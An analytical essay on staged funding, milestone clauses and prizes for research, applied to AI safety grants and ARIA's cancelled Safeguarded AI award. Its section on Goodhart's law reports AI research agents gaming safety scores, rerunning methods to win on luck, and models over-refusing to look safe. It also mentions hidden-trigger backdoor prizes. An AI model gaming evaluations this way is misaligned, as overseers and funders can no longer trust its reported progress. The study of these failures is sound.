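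*A Behavioral Study on Abandonment Decisions in Multistage Projects* (2020) found that participants in its experiments tended to abandon failing projects too late, though some abandoned projects too early. A funder worried about one of these mistakes should probably check for the other.

Staging can also fail because the funder does nothing. As of 2026, the US Department of Energy, ARPA-E's parent, had left thousands of projects unresolved for more than a year, according to Latitude Media's *Most of the projects DOE canceled are still in limbo*. Among other things, the department had not responded when projects reached milestones meant to release more money. ARPA-E protects its teams from one version of this problem. Because Congress could cut the agency's budget to zero, ARPA-E sets aside the money for a project's full term in the first year. Teams can then lose their funding for poor progress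 but not because of a later budget cut.

### The first grant and the second

The Small Business Innovation Research programme, through which American federal agencies fund small technology firms, has two stages. At the Department of Energy, the first was a grant of $150,000 for early testing. Winners could then apply for a second grant of about $1 million. Howell (2017), in *Financing Innovation*, estimated the effect of each stage using the department's rankings of applicants over three decades.

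Officials ranked the firms in each competition and funded them from the top until the money ran out. The last firm to win and the first to lose were probably quite similar, so Howell could treat later differences between them as effects of the grant. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design. It is more convincing than comparing all winners with all losers, but it mainly measures the grant's effect on firms near the cut-off and provides little evidence about the best applicants.

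The first grant raised a firm's chance of later getting venture capital from 10 to 19 per cent, or about one additional firm funded for every eleven grants, which totalled $1.7 million. More than two-thirds of the effect came within two years. Patents and revenue also rose, and the effects were stronger for firms that were short of cash. Howell concluded that the grants helped because they paid for prototypes. The evidence did not support the other likely explanation, that investors took a grant as a sign that the firm was good.

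The second grant achieved much less than the first, although it was much larger. NBER's *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy*, Howell's own summary of the research, reports no measurable effect apart from a small increase in citation-weighted patents. Almost 40 per cent of first-stage winners never applied for the second stage. Firms that had already found private investors were especially likely to drop out, so the department was choosing its second-stage winners from a weaker group.

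Howell's study is good evidence for small early grants, but it doesn't show that they worked because the funding was staged. Howell compared firms that got $150,000 with firms that got nothing. To test staging, the department would have had to give some firms the full $1.15 million at the start.

Venture capital investment is also an imperfect measure of success here. Myers, Lanahan and Johnson (2025), in *Small Business Innovation Applied to National Needs*, reviewed four decades of evaluations of the programme and matched its awards to data on venture investments. They found that firms with these grants pursue very different strategies from firms with venture capital, though people often compare the two. A second grant could have helped a firm do useful work for a government agency without making it more attractive to investors.

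### Where the results conflict

The studies support different approaches, largely because the funders were paying different kinds of recipients. The HHMI results favour five years of security, ARPA-E's directors intervened every quarter, and the energy department got its best results from a small grant with no follow-up. HHMI's scientists had long records of excellent work, so the institute had less to learn from a trial. The energy department knew much less about its small firms, many of which had no other way to pay for a prototype. ARPA-E was in between, with projects that were risky but often had technical targets an engineer could check.

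Funders disagree about how closely they should be involved in research. HHMI mostly left its scientists alone between reviews, while ARPA-E's directors negotiated over the details of the work. Both approaches may be reasonable if what matters is how the funder responds to a bad result. HHMI was lenient at its first review, and ARPA-E's directors kept most of the projects that were rated red for a quarter. In the lemonade experiment, people stopped exploring in the version where low early profits automatically ended the game. None of the studies tested this explanation directly.

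The experiment is also the only one of the five studies that compared the same work with and without a threat to stop it. Its randomisation is a reason to trust it most, but its stakes were tiny. The studies of real funders involved larger stakes but did not randomise. I would rely more on the direction of the experimental result than on its size, and I would use ARPA-E mainly as evidence that a funder can review work often and still stop very little of it.

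### How far the results carry over to AI safety

Safety research is harder to evaluate than most of the work in these studies. Citations are a crude measure of a biologist's work, but they accumulate over the years as other laboratories build on a finding. A safety paper can be widely cited for a method that fails on the next generation of models. A battery developer can report energy stored per kilogram, but a team trying to show that a model has no hidden goals may have no agreed measure of progress.

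ARPA-E's methods should therefore carry over best to safety work with checkable outputs. Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues argued that the ARPA model suits only research that has a practical mission, deals with technologies early in their development, and falls in areas that the existing system serves badly. Much safety research plausibly meets that description.

The model also needs expert staff with the time and authority to intervene. ARPA-E had about 15 programme directors for a budget of roughly $280 million a year, or one for every $19 million. At that ratio, Coefficient Giving would need about eight full-time directors for the $157 million it spent on technical safety research in 2025. This is affordable, but developers and grantees often want to hire the same people who would do the job well. A funder without them would have to use simpler milestones and lose the flexibility that kept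 ARPA-E from stopping projects automatically.

HHMI's approach seems better suited to open-ended work, because it relies on expert judgement of a person's best research. But HHMI could choose from scientists who had already published for years. Safety research is a young field, and many applicants have short records. A funder that gave all of them five-year appointments would be much less selective than HHMI and could not expect the same gain in highly cited papers.

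AI models change within months, so a milestone agreed for the third year of a grant may refer to a system nobody uses any more. This is a reason to avoid fixed plans, but not necessarily to shorten grants. HHMI commits to a person and lets that person change topic, which would suit a fast-moving field quite well. ARPA-E's revisable milestones would also help.

The HHMI study measured output over many years, so a breakthrough in the sixth year counted as a success. That might be too late for a funder that expects the most dangerous systems to arrive soon. Such a funder could reasonably accept less exploration in return for earlier results, although the lemonade experiment suggests that pressure for early results does harm even over 20 short rounds.

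The results apply least well to rich AI developers. Howell found the largest effects among firms short of cash, which a large developer is not. The venture investors that Gompers studied had power because the companies they funded needed the next round to survive.

The comparison fits better within a developer, between management and its own staff. Management can act like HHMI and guarantee a safety team's positions for several years, or it can act like the experimenters who ended the game after ten rounds. A team that believes it has to show something useful by the next budget review will probably choose familiar projects. This is plausible, but nobody has tested it at an AI developer. It may be too pessimistic, because employees who lose a project can often move to another team, which works rather like the exit payment.

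Small safety companies are more like the firms in Howell's study. A start-up that sells tools for testing models may need money for a prototype before any investor will consider it, so a small first grant could make a large difference. The energy department's trouble with second grants could also recur, because the companies with the best commercial prospects would raise private money instead, leaving the funder to choose among the rest.

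Second grants could have quite different results in non-profit research. Nobody can sell a proof that a popular training method is unsafe, so a team that does excellent work in its first year may still have no private investor. The teams that apply for a second grant could then include the best ones, unless a developer has already hired them. Howell's weak result for second grants is therefore not a good reason for a philanthropy to stop after the first.

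## Milestones, tranches and payment on results

In the calculations so far, a project either passes or fails a milestone. To write a real milestone clause, the two sides have to agree who proposes the milestone, what counts as evidence, who judges it, how soon the funder pays, and what happens if the team only partly meets the milestone.

### What the clause has to settle

Researchers usually know better than the funder what they could achieve in a year, so it makes sense for them to propose the milestone. But they also have a reason to propose one they are sure to meet. The funder can challenge an easy target only if someone on its staff knows the work well enough to recognize one.

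The evidence required for a milestone needs to be specific. A promise to "show that the deception detector works" is likely to lead to a dispute a year later over whether the team has kept it. A better clause might require the detector to catch 90 per cent of deceptive answers from models the team has never seen, with few false alarms, and might allow only one official attempt.

A funder that judges results alone may be tempted to find fault when it is short of money. If the team has to agree with the verdict, the funder may find it hard to stop funding the work. An outside judge reduces both problems, but in a small field the best-qualified judges often know the team or compete with it.

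Delay is expensive too. A team with $2 million a year in salaries and overheads spends $500,000 during a three-month wait, and its best people may start looking for other jobs. The wait need not be long. According to Coefficient Giving, a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. The funder recently took 12 days from the first conversation to approve $10 million for an institute that will encourage mathematicians to work on AI safety. Checking a research result could take longer than approving a new grant like this one.

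Rules for partial results are the hardest to write. If the target is 90 per cent and the team reaches 89, an all-or-nothing clause withholds the entire next payment over one percentage point, which gives the team a strong reason to repeat the test until it passes by chance. Paying in proportion to the result avoids this sudden loss, but half the money may be useless if the next stage requires a complete computing cluster. The funder can also allow more time or lower the target, as ARPA-E's directors often did, provided it has someone with the authority and knowledge to decide.

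### A grant that grows with its results

Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, has proposed grants with payments that rise unusually steeply. *There should be $100M grants to automate AI safety* suggests that funders start with $5 million and, if all goes well, make a final payment more than 20 times as large. Most of the money would buy computing power and the use of AI systems that do safety research with little human help. Hobbhahn thinks that powerful AI may arrive soon, and that funders cannot put large sums to use quickly enough through ordinary grants.

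| Stage | For the research system | For staff and other costs | Total | What releases the next payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (one year) | $3 million | $2 million | $5 million | An agreed plot showing that more spending buys more safety |
| 2 | $10 million | $4 million | $14 million | For example, four more points on the plot, with little or no decline in returns |
| 3 | $100 million | $8 million | $108 million | |

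The plot has money spent on one axis and a measure of safety on the other. One of Hobbhahn's examples is the number of distinct "egregiously misaligned" features the system finds in a model, where a feature is a pattern inside the model that corresponds to a concept. A human expert would have to confirm that each one was serious. The researchers submit a plan and agree with the funder in advance on what the plot must show. Once they produce that plot, the funder pays quickly, and the third stage might follow the second within a few months.

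Hobbhahn's schedule has no rule for partial results. If only three of the four new points held up, the two sides would have to negotiate, with $108 million at stake.

Suppose that 30 per cent of projects pass the first milestone and 50 per cent of those pass the second. The expected outlay per project, in millions of dollars, is

5 + (0.3 × 14) + (0.3 × 0.5 × 108) = 5 + 4.2 + 16.2 = 25.4.

Paying for all three stages at the start would cost $127 million. The saving comes from the option to stop.

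The $25.4 million is an average. Seventy per cent of projects would cost $5 million, 15 per cent would cost $19 million, and 15 per cent would cost the full $127 million. A funder that started five projects with $127 million, their expected total cost, would have about a 56 per cent chance of running short, because the bill would be at least $147 million if any of the five reached the last stage.

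So the funder needs a much larger reserve than one based on the average. This matters because Hobbhahn wants funders to commit to the schedule publicly. He thinks few researchers now propose projects of this size because they don't expect anyone to pay for them, and that the people best suited to run one have other good options. They would be unwise to rely on a promise the funder probably can't keep.

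The schedule rewards research that can turn computing power into a measurable result. If a method stops improving after $10 million, the funder finds out before it pays another $100 million. The plot can't show whether the measure is still related to safety, and 85 per cent of the money depends on the second milestone.

Several readers raised versions of this problem in comments on the post. One argued that $100 million is a sizeable share of the money available for reducing catastrophic risk from AI, so a team that does very well on the measure ought to have removed a sizeable share of the risk. The same reader doubted the example, because even a well-behaved model must be able to recognise terrible behaviour and would presumably have features for it. Another worried that each organisation would work in isolation to raise its own score.

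### A grant that grows with its staff

Coefficient Giving's grant to Resolution guarantees $108 million at the start, about two-thirds of Resolution's $160 million. In Hobbhahn's schedule, about 4 per cent of the money is unconditional, and the last payment would be $108 million.

Coefficient Giving had little choice but to judge the organisation's people, since the organisation had barely had time to produce results. According to Pirate Wires (2026), the organisation was founded in June 2026 and announced the grant in early July. Its head, Geoffrey Irving, had been chief scientist of the British government's AI Security Institute, and other founders came from there and from Timaeus, a research group that studies how neural networks learn. HHMI's approach was similar, but it backed individual scientists rather than a new institution. Confirming the money took six weeks from the first conversation.

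The other $52 million depends on hiring and compute. Resolution aims to have 40 to 80 staff within two years. The condition is sensible because, if Resolution hires slowly, Coefficient Giving can spend some of that money elsewhere instead of leaving it idle in Resolution's account.

A hiring condition rewards growth, which can cause problems. Managers who need more staff to release a payment may accept weaker candidates or recruit from other safety organisations. Resolution acknowledges that experienced researchers are scarce and that it may worsen the shortage. A researcher who leaves another safety group to join Resolution counts fully towards its hiring, but adds much less to the total amount of safety research. The compute condition is also easy to satisfy in the wrong way, since almost any research team can find a use for more computing power, so someone has to judge whether the need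 is real.

Neither condition tests the research itself. Resolution plans to automate much of its own work and describes telling real progress from apparent progress as key to doing so, and its funder has to make the same distinction.

This design lets the team report bad news without losing money. Resolution counts evidence that alignment is hard as a useful result. In Reed's account of Irving's plans, showing that an approach faces a fundamental obstacle could justify slowing down. Under Hobbhahn's schedule, the same discovery might appear as a flat line on the plot, and the funding would end.

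Funders will still judge Resolution on its results when it seeks more money. It originally hoped to raise $100–150 million, and to prepare for at least ten times as much if it could show that it was successfully exploring many lines of research in parallel. Funders would then be deciding whether to provide $1 billion or more, using much vaguer criteria than Hobbhahn's plot.

### What happens to a safety metric when money depends on it

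Goodhart's law is the tendency of a measure to become less reliable once people use it as a target. A safety metric may be informative while researchers use it only to understand their models. Once a payment depends on it, they have a reason to raise the number in the easiest ways available, some of which won't make any model safer.

*A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) cites work by Manheim and Garrabrant that divides Goodhart's law into four forms. Each could affect a safety grant.

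| Form | How it could affect a safety grant |
|---|---|
| Regressional | High scores are partly luck, so the team with the best score is probably not as good as it looks. |
| Extremal | The metric works over the usual range but fails at the extremes. Refusing more harmful requests makes a model safer, until it refuses nearly everything. |
| Causal | The team changes the sign of a problem without changing the problem. A model may stop mentioning deception in its written reasoning and continue to deceive. |
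| Adversarial | Someone learns how the test works and aims for the score. |

The regressional form requires no bad behaviour. Suppose a team's score combines true quality and luck, which vary by the same amount between teams and both follow a bell curve. A team that scores ten points above average is then, on average, only five points better than average. A funder that pays the highest scorer should therefore expect that team to be less good than its score suggests.

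Two experiments at Anthropic show how this can happen in safety research. The researchers were AI agents, which most of Hobbhahn's money would pay for. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine agents the problem of training a strong model with only a weaker model as its teacher, a stand-in for humans supervising systems more capable than themselves. A score of 0 means the strong model does no better than its teacher, and 1 means it does as well as if it had been trained on the correct answers.

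Two human researchers spent seven days on existing methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days for about $18,000. On a plot of spending against safety, this result would look like a strong reason to make the next payment.

Results were less impressive in further tests. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method scored 0.94 on mathematics problems and 0.47 on coding problems. The second-best scored 0.75 on mathematics and worsened results on coding. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the leading methods on a production model, Claude Sonnet 4, the improvement was too small to distinguish from noise.

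The agents also raised their scores without solving the problem, in ways that none of the human researchers had predicted. When the researchers blocked one method, the agents found others. Limiting how often an agent could submit its work for scoring helped only when the limit was very strict, around ten submissions over hundreds of hours of research. On mathematics and coding, methods that exploited accidental patterns in the data even passed a test on harder problems, so a funder may need a test built from entirely different material.

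*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) describes a more general form of the same pattern, in which each repair to an evaluation tends to be followed by gaming in some area that nobody was monitoring. This resembles Holmstrom and Milgrom's result about unmeasured work, with an AI agent in place of the employee.

Judging results on several tests can make improvements more likely to carry over to new ones. In a later study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner asked AI agents to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and flattery. When the agents aimed to improve a single benchmark (a standard set of test questions), the gains did not carry over to other tests. When they had to improve three to five benchmarks at once, the top method for each behaviour also did better than the untrained model on a benchmark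 the agents never saw.

The study also shows why a funder should look for the easiest way to pass its own milestone. In one week-long run, the highest-scoring model got 48 out of 100 on a combined safety measure, but Chen and colleagues rejected it because it refused too many harmless requests. The best model they accepted scored 22. They had added the check on refusals beforehand because refusing more is the easiest way for a model to look safer. Without that check, a funder paying by score would have chosen a much less useful model.

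Even so, the accepted model only just met the limit on refusals. For half of the behaviours in the main experiments, instruction-following scores fell by about ten points, but the check on general ability allowed this because its test was too small to distinguish such drops from chance. Work towards a milestone with this kind of safeguard will tend to use up whatever margin the safeguard allows.

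Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 per cent. In 26 of the 39, the agent had run the same method again to get a better score by chance. Human researchers under pressure can do this too, and a clause that counts only the best result encourages it.

### Whether a failed metric is a good reason to stop

Hobbhahn expected the objection from Goodhart's law and conceded that it might be right. He replied that funders should look for more robust metrics, and that if every metric for a programme eventually fails in this way, that is useful evidence that the programme should probably stop.

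The first experiment partly supports him. The agents' score meant little outside the original setting, which the researchers discovered by running a few more tests. A funder that had run such tests would have learned, for far less than $100 million, that the method was not ready for a larger payment.

But a failed metric may show only that the metric was bad, or that someone applied the method badly. Wen and colleagues suspected that their simple way of scoring answers caused the weak result on Claude Sonnet 4, and they tried only one of the agents' ideas. A funder that stopped there might have dropped a good line of research. Hobbhahn's reply is more persuasive after several different metrics have failed than after one.

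The larger difficulty is that the funder has to notice the failure. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) argues that much alignment research involves judgements that experts get systematically wrong. Researchers can't safely release a possibly dangerous system to see whether it causes a disaster, so they use indirect tests and have to judge what the results imply. If AI agents learn to produce work that human reviewers approve of, the remaining mistakes will mostly be ones that reviewers tend to miss. The plotted results would keep improving, and the funder would have no evidence of failure to act on.

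Irving co-wrote the paper, and Resolution lists the same problem among the reasons its plan might fail. Bowkis and colleagues compare people overseeing highly automated research to a funding body judging a grant's output. In Hobbhahn's scheme, the actual funder would be one step further away, because it would judge the people who judge the agents.

Chen and colleagues' results make this look less hopeless for problems researchers already know how to test. But they acknowledge that their findings may not apply to the harder judgements that worry Bowkis and colleagues, and that some failures are too new or rare to have a benchmark.

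A funder is more likely to notice that a metric has stopped tracking safety if it pays for an independent test that the team has not seen. Suppose a third of the projects that pass Hobbhahn's second milestone pass only because their metric no longer tracks safety. The funder then wastes an average of $36 million for every project that passes. A $1 million test would be worth its cost if it caught one in 36 of the bad projects, provided it rarely stopped good ones.

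There may be worse outcomes than wasted money. Bowkis and colleagues mainly fear that convincing but mistaken research will persuade a developer to release a dangerous system. Hobbhahn, in reply, treats a failed metric as a reason to stop spending, but if nobody detects the failure, the project might end with published results that a developer wrongly relies on.

### Prizes

A funder can avoid paying for unsuccessful work by offering a prize. The funder describes the result it wants and pays whoever produces it. Delaney, in *AI safety prizes*, calls this pull funding and contrasts it with the push funding of an ordinary grant.

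Prizes are most attractive when nobody can predict who will succeed and solutions are easy to check. A grantmaker has to guess which applicants are capable, whereas a prize lets people act on what they know about their own ability but can't easily prove. A prize can also draw in people from other fields, as DARPA's contests did for self-driving vehicles, and its publicity can attract more effort than the money alone would.

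Some kinds of safety research meet these conditions better than others. Delaney thinks the best candidates are devices for verifying how a data centre uses its chips, because a funder can specify them in technical detail. The funder could promise to buy a set number of devices that meet the specification, or reward a working prototype. Delaney is pessimistic about writing similar criteria for alignment. Methods for controlling a model that may be misaligned fall in between, since a contest could measure how reliably a weak model catches harmful actions by a stronger one.

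Past AI safety prizes have been small. The trading firm Jane Street and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel offered $50,000 for working out what triggered hidden behaviour deliberately built into a model. Entries were easy to judge because the organisers knew the answer. Open Philanthropy recommended $75,000 for a contest on how to design AI systems that do not resist being shut down, according to Longterm Wiki's *AI Alignment Awards*. Proposals for such designs are much harder to compare.

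A prize with badly written conditions is especially exposed to Goodhart's law, because all the money depends on meeting them. A panel of experts can judge more flexibly, but competitors then have a reason to guess what the panel likes. Prizes also discourage teams from sharing early results, so several teams may pay to discover the same thing. Prizes probably have little effect on the staff of rich AI developers. Delaney suggests that some prizes could be open only to outsiders, who are more likely to be motivated by the cash.

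Delaney also argues that philanthropists with fast-growing investments should prefer to pay later, since waiting could more than double the money available. A reader replied that this works only if the funder expects higher returns than the competitors do. If both can double their money in a year, $2 million next year is worth no more to a team than $1 million today.

The most serious problem with prizes for many safety researchers is that they would have to pay their own costs until they won. Suppose a team needs $500,000 to reach a partial result, with a 40 per cent chance of success, and then another $1.5 million to finish, with a 50 per cent chance. Its expected cost is $1.1 million and its overall chance of finishing is 20 per cent, so a single final prize must be at least $5.5 million for the team to break even. The team must also find up to $2 million in advance and be willing to lose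 it, which a small non-profit usually can't do, however good its idea.

An intermediate prize can fix much of this. If the funder pays $1.5 million for the partial result and $3 million for the final one, the team needs only $500,000 of its own. The funder's expected payment rises from $1.1 million to $1.2 million. If the final prize were much smaller, a team that had won the first $1.5 million would do better to keep the money and stop. If several teams competed, each would have a lower chance of winning, so the prizes would have to be larger.

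Delaney would make intermediate prizes conditional on sharing the findings, which reduces duplicated work. Promising failures would also earn prizes, which would help teams whose best ideas don't work at first. But someone has to decide which failures are promising, and prizes were supposed to avoid this kind of difficult judgement. A small grant for the first $500,000, followed by a prize, might be simpler, and Delaney recommends combining the two for people who can't afford the risk.

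One reader of Delaney's essay proposed a $1 billion fund for work whose value takes years to become clear. The fund would cover ten years of work. Each year's work would be judged once a year for the following ten years, and each time a new jury would award $10 million to whoever had done most in the year under review to make things go well. Research that looked unimportant after one year could still win after eight, though someone else would have to pay the researchers' salaries in the meantime.

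## A staged public award: the UK's Safeguarded AI programme

Prizes pay researchers only after they have done the work, but in 2025 the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government agency that funds ambitious research, paid several teams to write proposals for a much larger award. The larger award, which ARIA cancelled before choosing a winner, had milestones, an end date, a co-funding requirement, a sustainability target and rules about governance, so almost every kind of funding condition applied to a single piece of safety research.

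### What the research was for

The award was part of Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that runs from mid-2024 to the end of 2027. ARIA wanted to make powerful AI usable in places such as electricity grids, where mistakes can have serious consequences, without having to trust the AI itself.

Suppose a grid operator wants AI software to balance supply and demand. Experts, with help from AI assistants, write a mathematical model of the grid and define what counts as safe. A powerful AI system in a sealed facility then designs the control software and writes a proof that, according to the model, the chance of an unsafe event stays below an agreed limit. A much simpler program checks the proof. If the check fails, a more cautious backup takes over. ARIA called this arrangement a gatekeeper. People would still have to trust the model and the checker, but those are easier to inspect than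 a large AI system.

The cancelled award was for Technical Area 2, the machine learning part of the programme. The winner would have adapted existing AI models to write the mathematical models, reason about them, prove plans safe and produce the control software. Technical Area 1 was building the language and tools for this work, and Technical Area 3 was to test the results in particular industries.

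ARIA thought the machine learning work could be dangerous if it succeeded, because the same abilities could be used to cause harm. It therefore wanted one organisation with strict security and an unusually independent board to do all of the work.

### Paying for proposals

In Phase 1, ARIA offered £1 million in total to up to five teams. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2025), the call for Phase 1 proposals, each team would have the equivalent of one or two people working full time for 3.5 months. The teams had to write an application for Phase 2, and could spend some of the money on lawyers and accountants to set up a new organisation. ARIA also offered each team at least two 90-minute meetings with the programme director, David Dalrymple, and the scientific director, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

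ARIA said that splitting the funding would let more teams prepare a careful proposal and make the large award less risky. Phase 1 was cheap compared with the £18 million that ARIA planned to spend in Phase 2. But the teams didn't have to do any machine learning research, so ARIA could learn how well they planned, recruited and raised money, though not much about whether their methods would work.

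Phase 1 was also a loose stage gate, because teams without Phase 1 money could still apply for Phase 2. Those that missed the first deadline could send a shorter proposal by mid-August and, if ARIA liked it, get a meeting but no money. ARIA warned that it might fund nobody if no team gave it enough confidence.

ARIA later said that it had funded "a handful of teams" in Phase 1. *Safeguarded AI*, ARIA's list of the programme's researchers as of June 2026, includes 22 theory projects but no Phase 1 teams, so it is unclear whether any of those teams was an AI developer or was backed by one.

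### The terms of the £18 million award

ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2025), the Phase 2 call, offered one grant running from early 2026 to the end of 2027. Applicants would propose technical milestones, and ARIA would refine and agree them with the winner at the start. The winner would report on progress and costs every quarter. ARIA did not tie a stated share of the £18 million to any milestone, so the milestones look more like ARPA-E's adjustable targets than the payment triggers in Hobbhahn's schedule.

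Applicants also had to propose a numerical measure for each part of the research and find out how well off-the-shelf tools already scored on it. They had to forecast how the scores would change over two years, allowing for both their own work and general progress in AI. Any safety funder can use such forecasts to estimate how much difference its money would make. If a team expects to raise a score from 20 to 70, but ordinary models would reach 60 without the team's work, the funding would add only ten points.

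Most of the application, however, was about the organisation. Applicants could use up to 40 pages to answer questions about governance, money, security and staff, but only ten for the technical plan.

The co-funding requirement had become stricter. In August 2024, ARIA's *Request for Expressions of Interest* (2024) said the agency strongly expected the new organisation to find at least one other funder before the programme ended. By April 2025, ARIA wanted evidence of outside commitments before choosing a winner. These commitments had to total at least 20 per cent of ARIA's grant, or £3.6 million, and would pay for non-research costs as well as add to the research budget. An organisation that raised the minimum would have had £21.6 million, one-sixth of it from outside funders.

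ARIA let donors make their commitments conditional on its award. Without that condition, few donors would have given £3.6 million to an organisation that might never get the other £18 million. The condition also reduced the expected cost of a commitment. If five teams had equal chances and ARIA was certain to pick one, a donor that backed one team would pay £720,000 on average. A donor could also promise the same £3.6 million to all five, because only one could win.

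ARIA counted outside commitments in a team's favour, but a donor could reason that it would pay only if ARIA's experts had approved the team. A commitment was therefore fairly weak evidence that the donor had examined the team closely, and ARIA and the donor could each end up relying on the other's judgement.

Applicants also needed a plan for lasting income from other sources, during and after the programme, so that the organisation could become independent of ARIA. They would have had two years to carry out the plan, and would have had to keep much of their best work secret from the donors and customers they were trying to attract.

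ARIA intended the governance rules to outlast its funding. It required a diverse board whose sole mission was to ensure that decisions about developing, deploying and releasing the technology served humanity. It also asked applicants how they would make features such as non-profit status as hard as possible to change, and how they would stop inventions from leaving through a spin-off, a restructuring or an exclusive licence.

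### A non-profit beside an AI company

ARIA did not allow for-profit companies to host the research, or universities to host it directly, because it did not expect them to meet its standards for governance and security. An AI company could, however, create an affiliated non-profit in the UK. The two could share a brand and staff, and the company could give the affiliate money or license technology to it, but the affiliate needed its own board and legal structure.

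In its *TA2 — Request for Expressions of Interest*, ARIA invited established AI labs to help start the new organisation. It later described the award as a way for those labs to sell their AI to more kinds of critical infrastructure.

With separate accounts, ARIA could have checked that its £18 million was not paying the parent company's general costs, which is difficult when a developer receives a restricted grant. It would have been harder to find out whether the parent had cut similar work of its own in response.

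A separate board also gives the affiliate only limited independence if the parent controls what it needs. The planned research started from an existing frontier model, one of the most capable available. A parent that supplied the model, the compute and some of the staff could slow the project without a vote on the board. ARIA seems to have recognised this risk, since it asked applicants how they would get enough compute and money without compromising their governance.

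The co-funding requirement would have been much easier for an affiliate to meet than for a new team. ARIA asked for commitments from "non-ARIA sources", which seems to include a parent company. At Anthropic's 2025 rate of spending, £3.6 million would cover roughly six hours of compute and infrastructure. New founders would have had to persuade donors to commit the same amount. Donors' commitments would show that outsiders believed in the team, whereas a parent company's would show only that it was rich.

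### The cancellation

Phase 2 applications were due on 1 October 2025, and ARIA planned to interview a shortlist in November. On 28 November it published *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview in which Dalrymple explained why there would be no award.

Dalrymple said that every frontier model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than he had expected. Measurements by METR, a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do, showed the same pattern across four or five models. He now expected many of the capabilities that the winner was supposed to develop to "come online soon by default", so a dedicated team seemed much less valuable than when the programme began.

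Dalrymple did not at first think it was possible to abandon the selection so close to the closing date. In a conversation with ARIA's chief technology officer and Nora Ammann, the programme's technical specialist, he mentioned that they would more likely than not choose nobody. The chief technology officer asked what would happen if they stopped immediately. Dalrymple quickly agreed to stop, and so did ARIA's chief executive when they called him.

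Although no applicant had missed a milestone, a few experts changed their minds about what the research was worth, and they had the authority to act on their new judgment. ARPA-E's directors have similar authority, but they have mostly used it to change projects that were already running.

ARIA moved the £18 million to the tools in Technical Area 1. Ammann confirmed this in *Safeguarded AI*, the revised programme plan of May 2026. The tools would now serve a wider range of uses, such as checking software and computer chips, and AI agents would do much of the work with them. Dalrymple argued that AI developers want difficult new tasks to train their models on, and that a proof checker gives feedback that is hard to cheat. A proof has to cover every case, including inputs that a set of tests could miss. Proofs would avoid some of the problems with safety metrics, although a model can still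 prove the wrong thing if people have defined safety incompletely.

The change almost reversed ARIA's approach to secrecy. The cancelled award would have kept the most sensitive work inside one secure non-profit. The tools are open source, so any AI developer can use them without accepting ARIA's governance rules.

### What ARIA did next

ARIA made a second cut in 2026. According to the programme's main page, *Safeguarded AI*, ARIA dropped the planned second phase of Technical Area 3, which would have funded applications in physical systems such as energy networks. Existing projects could finish, and ARIA considered extensions for a few that had done exceptionally well. It shifted its focus to cybersecurity, where it thought reliable tools were most urgently needed. Dalrymple became a technical adviser to the programme, and Ammann succeeded him as director.

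By then ARIA had given further reasons for the change of direction. It had hoped to build agreement that powerful AI should be used only through gatekeepers. Ammann wrote that timely international agreement on this had become less likely, so the programme would focus on making society more resilient. ARIA had also concluded that developers would make high-risk AI openly available, contrary to one of its original hypotheses.

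In May 2026 ARIA opened a new competition for teams to build security-critical software and prove that it has the required security properties. The call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), set very different terms from those of the cancelled award.

| | Cancelled award | Cybersecurity call |
|---|---|---|
| Money | £18 million | £20 million |
| Recipients | One organisation | Three to six building teams and one team to attack their work |
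| Length | Two years | 10–15 months |
| Checks on progress | Agreed milestones and quarterly reports | A new target every eight weeks |
| Who could apply | Non-profits, including companies' affiliates | Companies, universities and non-profits |

Each building team gets about £2.5 million to £3.5 million and works in eight-week cycles. The team spends six weeks building and proving a piece of software, and attackers then have a week to break it. In the last week, the team reviews the results and chooses its next target, which ARIA has to approve. If AI improves faster than expected, ARIA can make the next target harder within two months. Under its earlier single two-year plan, ARIA felt it had to cancel everything.

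Short cycles suit this work because a computer can check the proofs and an attacker can show that a system has failed.

ARIA planned to spend £10 million on a rolling call shared by Safeguarded AI and another programme, Scaling Trust. According to ARIA's funding page, *Safeguarded AI*, building teams can apply at any time while the call is open, and ARIA reviews applications every quarter. It again reserves the right to make no awards in a given round.

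### Whether ARIA was right to stop

ARIA's main argument was that others would do the work anyway. Suppose the winning team had a 30 per cent chance of success, and success was worth £200 million to the public. The award would be worth £60 million on average and cost £18 million. Now suppose ARIA comes to believe that AI developers have an 80 per cent chance of producing the same capabilities without its help. If duplicating them is worth nothing, the award's average value falls to 20 per cent of £60 million, or £12 million. ARIA should then cancel it, even though the team is as capable as before. With these numbers, the award breaks even if there is a 70 per cent chance that others will do the work.

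There is some evidence that Dalrymple's forecast was right about software. In its cybersecurity call, ARIA cited a benchmark of 12,504 tasks in which off-the-shelf models had to write programs and prove them correct. The models succeeded on 27 to 82 per cent of the tasks, depending on the programming language. It is less clear how soon such models will be able to do the same for a power grid or a hospital. Ammann's plan treats the speed of progress beyond cybersecurity as an open question.

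The calculation also changes if it matters who controls the capabilities. Suppose they would be worth only £100 million in a developer's hands, because the developer would not accept ARIA's rules on security and release. An accountable non-profit would then add £100 million even if a developer got there first. The average value of the award, in millions of pounds, would be

0.3 × (0.2 × 200 + 0.8 × 100) = 36,

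which is twice its cost. General progress in AI was never going to produce an independent board with a public mission, and that was what most of the application was about. This is probably the best argument against the cancellation. Its force depends on how much protection one careful organisation could provide, and ARIA may have thought the answer was very little once developers were making similar capabilities openly available.

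ARIA was able to stop partly because it was running late. In August 2024 it expected to open Phase 1 that year, but it didn't open it until April 2025. On the original schedule it might well have made the award by the middle of 2025, and Dalrymple would then have changed his mind after the team had hired its staff. Phase 1 did little to inform the decision, which was prompted mainly by the developers' new models.

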